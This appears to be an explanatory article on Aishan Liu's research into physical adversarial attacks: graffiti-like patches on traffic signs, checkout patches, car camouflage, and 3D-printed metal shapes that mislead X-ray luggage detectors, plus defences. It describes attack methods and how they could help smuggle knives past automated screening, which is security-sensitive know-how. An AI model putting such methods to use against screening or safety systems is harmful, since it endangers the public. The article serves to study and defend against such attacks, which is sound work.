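# Aishan Liu's research on physical-world adversarial attacks against vision models

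## Who Aishan Liu is and what a physical-world attack is

Aishan Liu is a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing who studies adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Many of Liu's papers deal with physical-world attacks, in which the attacker changes a real object or scene that a camera or scanner then captures. The change may be as small as a sticker on a traffic sign or as large as the paintwork of a car.

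Liu earned all three degrees at Beihang, finishing a doctorate in 2021 under Wei Li and Xianglong Liu. Liu interned at Tencent's AI Lab in 2019 and made research visits to Dacheng Tao at the University of Sydney in 2020 and Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021. Liu is now an associate professor in Beihang's State Key Laboratory of Software Development Environment. Liu's own list, *Selected Publications*, begins with a 2025 Chinese textbook, written with five co-authors, whose title means "Introduction to AI Security". The list also includes work on fairness, language models and backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model).

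The research on physical attacks is a loose program of joint papers by a changing group, and Aishan Liu's role varies from paper to paper. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work on a paper, while the corresponding author takes responsibility for it and has often supervised it. Liu is first author of some of these papers, corresponding author of others, and listed in the middle of a long author list on several. The surname can cause confusion because Xianglong Liu, Aishan Liu's doctoral supervisor, is a co-author of most of the papers, and Shunchang Liu is the first author of one.

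### From altered pixels to altered objects

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns a probability for each label it knows. Training adjusts the model's internal weights, using gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error. The same calculation works on the pixels. Hold the weights fixed, and the gradient shows which way to nudge each pixel so that the error grows. The simplest attack does this in one step:

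$$X_{adv} = X + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y)\big)$$

Here $X$ is the image, $y$ its true label, $J$ the model's error and $\epsilon$ the most that any pixel may change. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio ran this attack on 50,000 images in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a change of only 2 halved the classifier's accuracy. Changes of up to 16 look like faint noise or go unnoticed. Much larger random noise causes far fewer errors, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

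This is a digital attack, since it changes the pixels of an image that already exists. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, a paper on painted cars, set out the digital and the physical case side by side. In the digital case the attacker looks for an image $I_{adv}$ such that

$$F(I_{adv}) \neq y \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert I - I_{adv} \rVert < \epsilon$$

where $F$ is the model and $I$ the original image. In the physical case there is no image to edit yet, only an object with a shape $M$ and a surface texture $T$. The attacker looks for a new texture $T_{adv}$ such that

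$$F\big(R((M, T_{adv}), c)\big) \neq y \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert T - T_{adv} \rVert < \epsilon$$

$R$ is the process that turns the object into an image, and $c$ is the viewing conditions, such as camera position, distance and light. The attacker chooses the texture but not the conditions, so a single texture has to work for many values of $c$. The limit on visibility also applies to the object's surface, and in practice it is much looser than the limit on pixels.

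In the formula, $R$ can be a real camera or rendering software. Researchers normally need software to design the texture, because they cannot compute gradients through a real street. They may then test the result with a printed object and a camera, or only in a simulator. Both tests fit the definition, but only the camera test shows that the attack works on a real object.

Wang, Liu and colleagues break the process into finer steps in their 2023 survey of more than 100 studies, *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, which has nearly the same title as the 2016 paper. An attacker computes a pattern, then manufactures it, and a sensor turns it back into data. The last two steps each lose information. A coarse printer or rough paper blurs the pattern, and then weather, viewing angle and camera quality degrade it further. According to the survey, this is why most physical attacks use patches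 or textures that are "perceptible but not conspicuous" instead of near-invisible noise.

### Why pixel attacks fail on paper

Kurakin and colleagues measured this loss by printing clean and altered images on an office printer, photographing the sheets with a phone in normal indoor light, and running the classifier on the photos. The destruction rate is the share of successful digital attacks that stop working after the photo. It was 12.5% for the one-step attack with pixel changes of up to 16. An iterative attack, which changed each image in many small steps towards its least likely label, lost far more of its effect. It reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1% on the digital files, but accuracy on the photos was 60%, compared with 71% for photos of clean images. This is probably because the iterative attack relies on exact relations between pixel values, which printing and photographing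 disturb. In separate software tests, changing brightness and contrast had little effect on the attacks, but blur, noise and image compression undid up to 80–90% of the iterative ones.

The phone in that experiment pointed almost straight at the page, but a car's view of a sign changes as it approaches. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this makes the threat much smaller. They attacked a detector, a model that draws a box around each object and names it, with altered stop signs printed on A4 paper. From half a metre, the detector found 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered with an iterative attack. From 1.5 metres it found 28% and 27%, but this is weak evidence that the attack stopped working, because the detector was already missing most of the clean signs. A test on a classifier is stronger evidence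 that distance matters, because a coarser pattern worked better from 1.5 metres than from half a metre. Each pattern seems to work best at a particular distance, and Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could build one that works across most views.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, gave a method for doing so in the same month. They called it expectation over transformation. Instead of searching for a change that works on one image, it searches for a change that works on average over many simulated views:

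$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \Big[ \log P\big(y_{target} \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda \, d\big(t(x'), t(x)\big) \Big]$$

The original object is $x$ and the altered version is $x'$. Each $t$ is one random transformation, such as a rotation combined with dimmer light and camera noise, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the range from which the method draws them. The first term rewards a high probability for the attacker's chosen wrong label. The second penalises a visible difference $d$ between the two versions, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms. Since nobody can compute the average over all possible views, the method draws a new sample at every step and uses it to adjust $x'$.

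Athalye and colleagues included the colour errors of their 3D printer among the transformations and then made two objects. In 100 photos of a printed turtle from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82% of the time and a turtle 2% of the time. It labelled a baseball as espresso, the intended result, in 59% of photos. This answered the argument that changes in distance and angle defeat such attacks, at least for a classifier and objects of this kind. But an attack that must work across a wider range of conditions generally needs a larger change to the surface, which tends to make it easier for people to notice.

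Liu adopted the technique early. In *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) average over views and lighting because shop cameras photograph goods from different sides. In *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) do the same for an embodied agent, a system that moves through a space and acts on what it senses, because its viewpoint changes as it moves.

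Faint pixel changes failed once printed partly because of limits in the early methods. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the print-and-photograph experiment but adds the straight-through estimator, a technique for computing gradients. With pixel changes of 16 or less, accuracy on the photos fell to zero in many cases. The test used only six source images, and printing distortion was still the main obstacle.

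### What the attacker can reach and know

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and what the attacker knows. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that work on adversarial examples for neural networks before 2016 assumed the attacker could feed data straight into the model. A physical attacker can change the scene in front of the camera but can't edit individual pixels in the resulting image.

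Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the model's internals and compute gradients on them, while in a black-box attack the internals are hidden. One black-box approach is to query the model repeatedly and learn from its outputs, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Harnessing Perceptual Adversarial Patches for Crowd Counting*, consider it poorly suited to the physical world. Every query would need an altered object in front of the camera and a way to read the model's output, and the operator of a surveillance camera is unlikely to provide either.

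The remaining option is transfer, in which the attacker builds the attack on a surrogate model that is open to inspection and relies on the target making the same mistake. Kurakin and colleagues showed this informally when printed images designed for one classifier also caused errors in a phone app that ran a different one. The black-box tests in the crowd-counting paper rely strictly on transfer. The researchers design a patch on one model and try it on others with no queries or further tuning. In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) apply the same procedure to metal objects in X-ray scans of luggage.

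A black-box attacker still knows something about the target. *X-Adv* assumes that the surrogate and target models perform the same task, which is a real advantage when the task is as narrow as finding prohibited items. In *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) use a setting between white-box and black-box, which they call "semi-whitebox". They train a network to produce patches for traffic signs. Training requires access to the target model, but the trained network can then produce patches without it.

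A white-box result shows what an unusually well-informed attacker could achieve, while a transfer result is closer to what an outsider could achieve. Transfer matters more for physical attacks than for digital ones because a single object may pass several cameras that run different models, and the attacker can't redesign it for each one. The 2023 survey by Wang and colleagues describes transferable physical attacks as still at an early stage, with only a few studies.

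### Two reasons for building attacks

Liu's papers give the same two reasons for studying adversarial examples. The 2019 traffic-sign paper says that they "pose potential security threats" to applications such as driving and face recognition, and that they offer insight into models' "strengths, weaknesses, and blind-spots". The checkout paper repeats the second point and adds that such insight can "help to build robust models". The paper on embodied agents says that an adversary could "force them to execute unexpected actions", and that attacks also offer a way to study systems that are otherwise hard to interpret.

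The two aims call for somewhat different work. The strongest possible attack is best for demonstrating a threat. The 2023 survey argues that testing a model before deployment doesn't require extreme strength, and that an attack that looks natural or works on many kinds of object may reveal more. Most of the papers focus on attacks. The crowd-counting paper is a partial exception because it also trains models on its own patches. This training reduced the average counting error on an unfamiliar dataset by as much as 376 people per image.

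The attack on embodied agents appeared in 2020 at the same conference as the checkout patches, a year before the car camouflage and three years before the X-ray work. Papers on vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, came later. The *Aishan Liu* entry in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists several on such models in driving, including Zhang and colleagues' *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) and Kong and colleagues' *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025). It also lists Hangtao Zhang and colleagues' *BadRobot* (2025), on robots controlled by a language model.

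| Year | Paper | Subject | Liu's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Liu and colleagues | Printed patches on traffic signs | First |
| 2020 | Liu and colleagues | Patches on shop goods | Joint first, with Jiakai Wang |
| 2020 | Liu and colleagues | Altered objects in simulated rooms, against embodied agents | First |
| 2021 | Wang and colleagues | Camouflage for cars | Second |
| 2021 (conference version 2022) | Liu and colleagues | Patches against crowd counting | Third, and corresponding author |
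| 2023 | Liu and colleagues | Metal objects in X-ray luggage scans | Joint first, with Jun Guo |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | Survey of physical attacks and defences | Eighth of nine |
| 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | Vision-language models for driving | Ninth of ten |
| 2025 | Zhang and colleagues (*BadRobot*) | Robots controlled by language models | Tenth of twelve |
| 2025 | Kong and colleagues | Camouflage against vision-language models for driving | Sixth of seven |

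## Printed patches and painted cars

The earliest of these attacks, from 2019, uses stickers that look like graffiti. Traffic signs in many old cities carry scrawls, and few people give them a second look. In *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN*, Liu and colleagues tried to make patches that pass for such scrawls and still cause errors. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a pair of networks that train against each other. Here the generator takes a hand-drawn doodle, the seed patch, and returns an altered version of it. The discriminator tries to tell clean images from images that carry a patch. The training objective has three terms:

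$$\min_G \max_D \; L_{GAN} + \lambda L_{patch} + \gamma L_{adv}$$

$L_{GAN}$ rewards the generator $G$ when the discriminator $D$ fails to detect the patch. $L_{patch}$ penalises any difference between the patch and the seed. $L_{adv}$ measures the target model's confidence in the true label, which the generator is trained to lower. A separate attention model finds the part of the sign that most affects a classifier's prediction, and the patch goes there.

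The patches cover about 1.5% of the image. On photos of German traffic signs, the target classifier was right 89.5% of the time without patches, 85.6% with the plain doodles and 12.5% with the altered ones, so hardly any of the drop came from covering part of the sign. On everyday photos from the ImageNet collection, the plain patches lowered accuracy by 20 points, and the altered ones brought it down to 25.0%. Loosening the limit on distortion cut accuracy on signs to 1.5%, slightly lower than two earlier methods had achieved, but the patches then looked less like doodles.

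For the physical test, Liu and colleagues printed four patches and stuck them on a real "20" speed-limit sign. They photographed it from one to five metres away and from up to 30 degrees to either side. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 17.2%. The effect is large, but the test used only one sign and did not include a plain doodle for comparison. The evidence that the patches look natural is weaker, since it consists of example images. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) describes the patches as "still not as realistic as real scrawls". Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021), in *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, similarly consider adversarial patches in general easy to detect because they clash with their surroundings.

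### One patch for many products

Automatic check-out uses a camera to identify and count a customer's goods. Liu and colleagues wanted a single patch that would fool these systems on almost any product, including products not used to design it. They built the patch using two biases that they attribute to image classifiers.

The perceptual bias is a strong reliance on texture. Liu and colleagues collected 200 hard examples, which are product photos that the model gets wrong or labels with little confidence, and blended their textures into one pattern. They did this by comparing Gram matrices, which record the visual features that tend to occur together, so the blend reproduces texture without copying the layout of any photo. They then used an attention map to select the most influential part of the blend as the patch's starting point. The semantic bias is the model's preference for certain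 features in each class. To exploit it, the researchers computed a prototype for each class, a synthetic image that scores as high as possible for that class and low for the rest. They trained the patch on these prototypes instead of on photos.

The finished patch covers less than 0.4% of the image. It cut the white-box model's accuracy to 5.42%, while three earlier methods left it between 19.78% and 38.89%. Both biases contributed. A patch that started from plain white left accuracy at 17.67%, and 1,000 prototypes did about as well as 2,000 photos. When the researchers used only 100 of the 200 product classes to design the patch, accuracy on the unseen classes was still 7.23%. The patch transferred less evenly to other models, with accuracy at 22.24% on ResNet-101, a close relative of the surrogate model, but 73.72% on the older VGG-16, where an earlier method did equally well.

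Liu and colleagues then put printed patches on four real products and submitted photos to two large shopping platforms, Taobao and JD. Accuracy fell from 100% to 56.25% on Taobao and from 95% to 55% on JD. Because these were black-box tests on commercial systems, they are stronger evidence than a test on another laboratory model. But a shopping platform only approximates a shop's checkout system, and the researchers did not report results for photos with an ordinary sticker in the same place.

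### Drawing a model's attention away from a car

A camera can't see a sticker from the other side of an object, but paint can cover several sides. In 2021, Wang, Liu and colleagues used paint in an attack on car recognition called Dual Attention Suppression (DAS). The name refers to the attention of both models and people. The attack tries to make a classifier rely less on the car without making the car more noticeable to people.

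Each filter inside an image classifier produces a feature map, a grid showing how strongly the filter responds at each place in the image. An attention map combines these grids for one class $y$:

$$S_y = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^y A^k\Big)$$

$A^k$ is the grid from filter $k$. The weight $w_k^y$ comes from gradients and reflects how much that filter raises the score for class $y$. ReLU sets negative values to zero. A high value, or hot pixel, marks a place that contributed strongly to the answer.

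DAS attacks this map because its designers expected different models to rely on similar parts of the same object, so a texture that disrupts one model's map should also disrupt the others. In a follow-up to DAS, *Generate Transferable Adversarial Physical Camouflages via Triplet Attention Suppression*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the maps of six models and found them similar. They used only one picture, of a panda, so the transfer tests are better evidence for the idea.

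To measure how concentrated the map is, DAS keeps the pixels above a threshold and groups those that touch into regions. The distraction loss is

$$L_d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{G_k}{N - N_k}$$

where $K$ is the number of regions, $G_k$ the sum of the values in region $k$, $N_k$ the number of pixels in that region and $N$ the number in the whole map. Suppose a map of 100 pixels has one hot region of 20 pixels, with values that sum to 16. The loss is $16/80 = 0.20$. If a new texture leaves two regions of 5 pixels, each summing to 2, each region gives $2/95$ and the average is about 0.02. Splitting a region lowers the loss even if no pixel cools. Two halves of 10 pixels, each summing to 8, give $8/90$, or about 0.09.

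The method repeatedly adjusts the texture to lower this loss, which makes the hot regions smaller, weaker and more scattered. $L_d$ does not specify a wrong label, so the attack relies on the classifier making some mistake once the evidence for the right answer is weak.

Left to itself, this process could produce a texture that looks like noise. DAS therefore starts from a familiar picture, a smiley-face sticker, and tries to preserve its outlines:

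$$L_e = \big\lVert (\beta E + 1) \odot (T_{adv} - T_0) \big\rVert_2^2$$

$T_0$ is the car's texture with the original picture on it, and $T_{adv}$ is the altered texture. $E$ is 1 on the edges of the picture and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ is pointwise multiplication. With $\beta = 8$, the value in the 2024 paper, a change on an edge counts nine times as much as the same change elsewhere, or 81 times as much after squaring. The reasoning is that people recognise pictures mainly by shape, so the attack can alter the areas between the lines more freely. A smoothness term adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages abrupt changes of colour.

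### Results in simulation and on a toy car

The main test took place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The researchers placed a car at 155 points and captured 100 views at each, varying distance and camera angle. Of the 15,500 images, they used 12,500 to design the texture and 3,000 to test it. The texture reduced the accuracy of ResNet-152, a classifier not used in the design, from 73.51% to 32.49%.

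Some of that 41-point drop has nothing to do with the attack. In the 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues also tested the plain smiley, without any adversarial changes, and it lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by 18 points. The same paper gives results for six classifiers, including the new attack, Triplet Attention Suppression:

| Classifier | Unaltered car | Plain smiley | DAS | Triplet Attention Suppression |
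|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 40.62% | 58.00% | 30.18% | 28.89% |
| ResNet-152 | 73.51% | 55.02% | 32.49% | 28.58% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 60.18% | 50.98% | 32.22% | 30.36% |
| DenseNet | 71.91% | 75.38% | 55.42% | 46.71% |
| Inception-V3 | 74.36% | 62.22% | 39.86% | 32.58% |
| GoogLeNet | 64.76% | 72.76% | 59.11% | 55.29% |

The plain smiley raised accuracy on three models and lowered it on three, with an average drop of less than 2 points, compared with 22.68 points for DAS. The optimised texture therefore has an effect beyond that of the smiley, and this effect transfers between models. But ResNet-152 is an unusually favourable example, and GoogLeNet's accuracy fell by less than 6 points.

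For the physical test in 2021, the researchers printed the textures, stuck them on a toy car rather than painting a full-size one, and took 144 photographs. ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 41.67% to 29.86%, or from 60 correct photographs to 43. The classifier was already wrong about most pictures of the unaltered toy, so the drop is weak evidence of how the attack would affect a system that recognises cars reliably. The camouflage had little effect on YOLOv5, a widely used detector that did recognise the toy reliably. Its score on P@0.5, which requires the right label and a box that overlaps the true one by at least half, fell from 100% to 92.36%.

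Triplet Attention Suppression adds a term to DAS that works in the opposite direction. Besides scattering the attention map for the correct class, it concentrates the map for a wrong class on the painted area:

$$L_l = \log \sum (1-m)\odot S_c \; - \; \log \sum m \odot S_c$$

Here $m$ marks the painted area and $S_c$ is the map for the wrong class $c$, which is the class the classifier assigns to the original picture. The idea comes from lateral inhibition in biology, where an active nerve cell suppresses its neighbours. In simulation, the new term alone lowered accuracy by 25.71 points on average, compared with 22.68 for the distraction loss alone and 27.15 for the two together.

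Wang and colleagues also took new photos of a toy car, 96 for each texture, in three indoor settings and one outdoors. Averaged over the six classifiers, accuracy was 58% on the unaltered toy, 40% with DAS and 33% with the new attack. The drops are larger than in 2021, and accuracy on the unaltered toy is higher but still low. The photo test did not include a plain smiley for comparison. Wang and colleagues also report misleading a commercial road-surveillance camera with the toy, but give only examples and no success rate. They leave a test on a real vehicle to future work.

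The idea that models share attention patterns also has limits. The new attack's average success rate was 47.63% on the six classifiers, which are all convolutional networks and apply small filters across an image. The rate fell to 29.51% on vision transformers, which divide the image into tiles and relate them to one another, and to 17.1% on vision-language models, where results ranged from 0.18% to 36.49%. Wang and colleagues suggest that attention may differ more between these kinds of model than among convolutional networks.

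The group that designed DAS also ran this re-test, and its comparison with rival attacks is not entirely even. Several rivals normally cover the whole car, but Wang and colleagues confined them to the area that DAS paints, and they give this as a reason for some of the weak results. Other groups have kept working on full coverage. *ACTIVE* (2023), from researchers in South Korea, covers a vehicle's entire surface to hide it from detectors at any viewpoint. *Transferable Adversarial Camouflage Attacks with Multi-layer Topology Tuning for Intelligent Vehicles* uses connected attention regions, as DAS does, but analyses them over several layers. It lists poor transfer between models and an unnatural look as common failings of existing camouflage, the two problems DAS was designed to solve.

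### How natural the camouflage looks

The DAS paper included a study in which 106 people scored the naturalness of each camouflage from 1 to 10. It published the results as percentages, so the typical score is hard to tell. The 2024 paper gives averages on the same scale from 165 people. DAS ranked first of nine camouflages but averaged only 4.22. Triplet Attention Suppression averaged 3.98, and Wang and colleagues attribute the lower score to a trade-off between strength and appearance. There is no score for an unaltered car, so the study supports the claim that DAS looks more natural than other attacks but doesn't show how far it is from looking ordinary.

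Liu and DAS's first author both contributed to a more demanding test of such claims, reported in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Of the 48 physical attacks they surveyed, 20 were claimed to be natural or stealthy, 11 of them without a supporting experiment. Li and colleagues then reproduced five vehicle attacks in CARLA, including DAS, and rendered 2,688 images with varied light, distance and angle. They recruited 126 people on campus, who viewed each image for 2.5 seconds in front of an eye tracker and rated its naturalness from 1 to 5.

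Unaltered cars averaged 3.93 for naturalness. The best attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77, and Li and colleagues conclude that DAS remains "far less natural than clean images". Eye tracking showed that people rated images as less natural when their gaze was more concentrated or rested more on the vehicle, so DAS's aim of escaping attention is sensible. But gaze patterns for DAS did not differ from those for the other attacks. Keeping the edges of a smiley face may make the texture easier to accept, but there is no sign that it keeps people from looking at the car.

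Changing the light, distance or angle raised naturalness by as much as 34.73%, while replacing the DAS smiley with a picture of a cat raised it by 5.04%. Some attacks changed rank when the angle or distance changed. This could help explain why MeshAdv came first in one study and DAS in the other, and it means a few well-chosen pictures can make almost any camouflage look good. Li and colleagues also trained a model to predict the ratings, since studies with people are slow and costly. Its predictions matched the human ranking fairly well on simulated images (a correlation of 0.75) but less well on 504 real photographs (0.43).

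### Patches that help recognition

Small printed patterns can mislead a classifier, but they might also help it classify correctly. Wang, Yin and colleagues, including Liu, designed printed frames that fit around an object such as a traffic sign without covering it (*Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, 2022). The frames are meant to help classifiers cope with snow, fog and blur as well as deliberate attacks. Whoever maintains the sign can add a frame without retraining any of the models that classify it.

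Each class of object has its own frame. The design begins with an empty frame $\delta^k$ for class $k$ and lowers

$$L_p = -\log P_M(\delta^k)$$

where $P_M$ is the probability that a trained model $M$ gives to class $k$ when it sees the frame alone. The researchers then refine the frame on photos of the class with four different classifiers, keeping the feature patterns that the four versions share so that the result transfers to other models.

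Wang and colleagues report that, across digital and physical tests, accuracy under noise and attack was on average more than 20 points higher with their defence than with others of this kind. The advantage over UnAdv, an earlier method that also adds helpful patterns to objects, reached 44.11 points on one network when both methods trained on several models. But UnAdv works much better with a single model, and in one such comparison the advantage was at most 10.81 points.

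The first step of the design also makes the improvement harder to interpret. It trains the frame, with no object inside, to look like a given class, so a classifier may be recognising the frame as much as the sign. This is useful in snow, but only if the frame is on the right sign.

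## Metal objects in X-ray luggage scans

Patches and camouflage change how a surface looks in visible light, which makes almost no difference to an X-ray scanner. In *X-Adv*, Liu and colleagues instead add small metal objects to a bag to fool detectors that search luggage scans for knives and other prohibited items. The shapes of these objects cause the detector to make mistakes about the prohibited item.

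### What an X-ray image records

A camera records light that bounces off a surface. A luggage scanner sends X-rays through the bag and measures how much comes out on the other side. If a beam of intensity $I_0$ enters a material of thickness $x$, the intensity that leaves it is

$$I = I_0 \, e^{-\mu x}$$

The attenuation coefficient $\mu$ depends on the material's density and atomic composition. Suppose a sheet of some material lets half of the beam through. A second identical sheet halves it again, which leaves a quarter. Layers of different materials combine in the same way, because their exponents add up:

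$$I = I_0 \, e^{-(\mu_1 x_1 + \mu_2 x_2 + \dots)}$$

A coat of paint is so thin that $e^{-\mu x}$ is almost 1, so a painted texture like the DAS camouflage would almost disappear. Overlapping objects blend into a darker patch instead of hiding one another as they would in a photograph. Both effects also make detection harder when there is no attack. *PAD-F* (2024), a paper on detecting rare prohibited items, lists two problems specific to X-ray images: the loss of fine surface detail and the way an object's appearance depends on its surroundings.

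Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) explain in *CRaFT-XDet* that a dual-energy scanner measures absorption at two X-ray energies. Absorption depends strongly on atomic number at the lower energy and mainly on density at the higher one. Together, the two measurements give partial information about the material, which the machine displays on the inspector's screen as a false colour, such as orange for organic substances. Because this is not the object's visible colour, an attacker can change only the object's shape, thickness and material.

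### Optimising a shape and a position

The problem has the same form as for painted cars, but $R$ is now a scanner instead of a camera, and the attacker chooses a shape $P$ and a position $C$ instead of a texture:

$$\min_{P,\,C} \; S\Big( f\big( R(x_1, \dots, x_m, \, x_{adv}^{P,C}) \big) \Big)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the contents of the bag, $x_{adv}$ is the added object, $f$ is the detector, and $S$ is a score for how well it performs.

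Manufacturers keep the details of $R$ secret, and these details differ between machines, so the attack cannot compute gradients through $R$ itself. Liu and colleagues approximated it by scanning samples of known thickness and fitting a curve that predicts an object's colour in the scan. The curve has the same exponential form as the attenuation law. The method computes gradients of the detector's error through this curve back to the surface of a 3D model, much as a differentiable renderer would, and adjusts the surface to increase the error. A penalty on uneven changes between neighbouring points prevents severe distortion.

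The approximation provides no gradient for position, and trying every combination would take too long, so Liu and colleagues use reinforcement learning. A small network takes a bag's X-ray image and proposes a position. Its reward rises with the detector's error, and its proposals improve over many attempts. The researchers rule out covering the prohibited item, since that would be ordinary concealment and not an adversarial example.

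The network used in this search needs an X-ray image of the bag, so a passenger would have to get a scan of the packed luggage before reaching the checkpoint.

### Results on existing scans

The main measure, mean average precision (mAP), combines the share of a detector's boxes that are correct with the share of items it finds, averaged over the kinds of item. It runs from 0 to 100. In the first tests, which were digital and white-box, the researchers added simulated objects to scans from OPIXray, a public dataset that covers five kinds of blade. DOAM, a detector designed for overlapping luggage, scored 74.02 on the original scans, 67.79 with an unoptimised object and 23.05 with *X-Adv*. *X-Adv* lowered the scores of three other detectors to between 19.20 and 23.33. Objects designed using one of those three detectors lowered DOAM's score less, to between 38.59 and 55.12.

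Much of the effect came from where the objects were placed. DOAM scored 51.64 when the optimised shapes were in fixed positions and 38.11 when they were placed at random inside the search area. The learned search therefore accounts for 15 to 29 points of the 51-point drop, depending on which placement it is compared with.

The attack was weaker on HiXray, a larger dataset of airport scans that includes batteries, liquids and electronics. It lowered DOAM's score from 63.43 to 38.96, while an unoptimised object lowered it to 54.23. Detection of laptops barely changed, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the laptops' size.

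A detector's mAP can fall without a knife getting through. Any wrong label counts as a success for the attack, and every class in OPIXray is a blade. If the detector labels a folding knife as a utility knife, its score falls but the alarm still goes off. False boxes also lower the score, although at a checkpoint they would draw attention to the bag. Liu and colleagues tested a second version designed to make the detector report only background. It lowered mAP less, to 38.82, but the detector missed 1,632 items, compared with 1,274 under the first version.

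### Printed objects in real luggage

For the physical test, Liu and colleagues designed 16 objects using a white-box copy of DOAM and made them with a 3D printer. They packed them with belongings borrowed from staff and students and collected 80 scans. They then ran the scans through three detectors trained on other images from the same kind of scanner: DOAM, LIM (also designed for X-ray images) and Faster R-CNN, a general-purpose detector. The scores are mAP:

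| Condition | DOAM | LIM | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added objects | 91.35 | 96.20 | 95.35 |
| Best position found by the search | 33.16 | 29.46 | 24.67 |
| After small shifts and rotations | 50.97 | 51.38 | 57.38 |
| Random position in the bag | 76.17 | 77.26 | 75.57 |

The attack lost very little of its effect in manufacturing. When the researchers simulated it on the same 80 images, the three detectors scored 30.28, 29.56 and 27.18, all within 3 points of the results with real objects at the best position. Faint pixel patterns lost much more of their effect when Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed them. A solid shape probably keeps more because it doesn't depend on exact colour values.

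Changes in position weakened the attack far more. DOAM lost 58 points at the best position, 40 after small shifts and 15 at random positions. Passengers can choose how to pack a bag, but they can't fully control how its contents settle on the way to the checkpoint or, as Liu and colleagues point out, the scanning angle. The best-position result is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what an attacker could expect.

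Even the 15-point drop may not be entirely due to the optimised shapes. In the digital test, adding an unoptimised object lowered DOAM's score by 6 points, and the physical test did not include an unoptimised object for comparison. The effect at random positions would be too unreliable for an attacker to count on, but it could still matter to an operator who screens thousands of bags.

The attack still worked, though less well, when the researchers placed the printed objects with kinds of prohibited item that they had not used in the design. DOAM scored 45.52 in this test, compared with 33.16 in the main test.

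### Which parts of the system were commercial

Liu and colleagues used a commercial X-ray scanner common at stations and airports, but they could not use its detection software, which was a trade secret. They substituted the three detectors in the table and describe Faster R-CNN as similar to the vendor's software, though outsiders cannot check that similarity. The experiment they describe therefore supports a narrower claim than their introduction, which says they "successfully attack a commercial X-ray security inspection system", and their ethics statement, which includes commercial systems among those that attackers can deceive.

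The test therefore shows that the printed shapes mislead academic detectors even when imaged by a real scanner. The vendor's software might make the same mistakes, or it might avoid them by using different training data or extra information about materials. Two of the co-authors, Renshuai Tao and Xianglong Liu, had helped to create DOAM, LIM and both public datasets, so the targets were not fully independent of the researchers. The result is stronger because the researchers fitted their approximation on one model of scanner and ran the physical test on another.

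### Software and human inspectors

*X-Adv* tests software that assists inspectors, but no inspectors took part in the experiment. So it does not measure how often a person would miss the item, which is still visible in the scan, or whether the odd metal shapes would look suspicious. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a smuggler would still struggle to get past a checkpoint because people also check the luggage, and they advised an airport to pay attention to its use of human inspectors.

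Since then, some checkpoints have been able to rely less on people. *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), by the Swiss security research centre CASRA, distinguishes older software that recognises explosives by their material from newer software that also recognises prohibited items by shape. It describes the risks of the newer software as not yet researched. The European Commission (2023) amended its aviation security rules to account for this software.

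In April 2026, the trade magazine Passenger Terminal Today reported that a Smiths Detection system had gained certification for "alarm-only" screening, which lets operators look only at bags that the software flags. A list that the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) published in July includes such software from two developers. According to ECAC's page *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*, the evaluation is not itself an approval, and each member state decides whether to grant one.

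Without routine review, an item that the software misses may never reach a human inspector. But the results of *X-Adv* don't carry over directly to these systems. Liu and colleagues designed their shapes for flat images, while Smiths Detection (2026) says its software runs on a CT scanner, which combines many X-ray views into a 3D image.

### Defences and the XAD dataset

Liu and colleagues tried three defences. The simplest added random patches resembling the adversarial objects to the training images. This raised DOAM's score under attack from 23.05 to 46.69 in the digital test and from 33.16 to 51.16 in the physical one, and lowered its score on clean scans by less than 1 point.

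Adversarial training, in which a detector learns from attacked examples, did better. Training a detector called SSD on *X-Adv* objects raised its score under attack from 19.20 to 53.47, and it scored 73.49 on clean scans. In the physical test, the defended detector still scored much lower under attack (59.15) than on clean scans (91.12). Training on ordinary pixel attacks gave little protection, which suggests that a detector needs to train on the kind of attack it will face.

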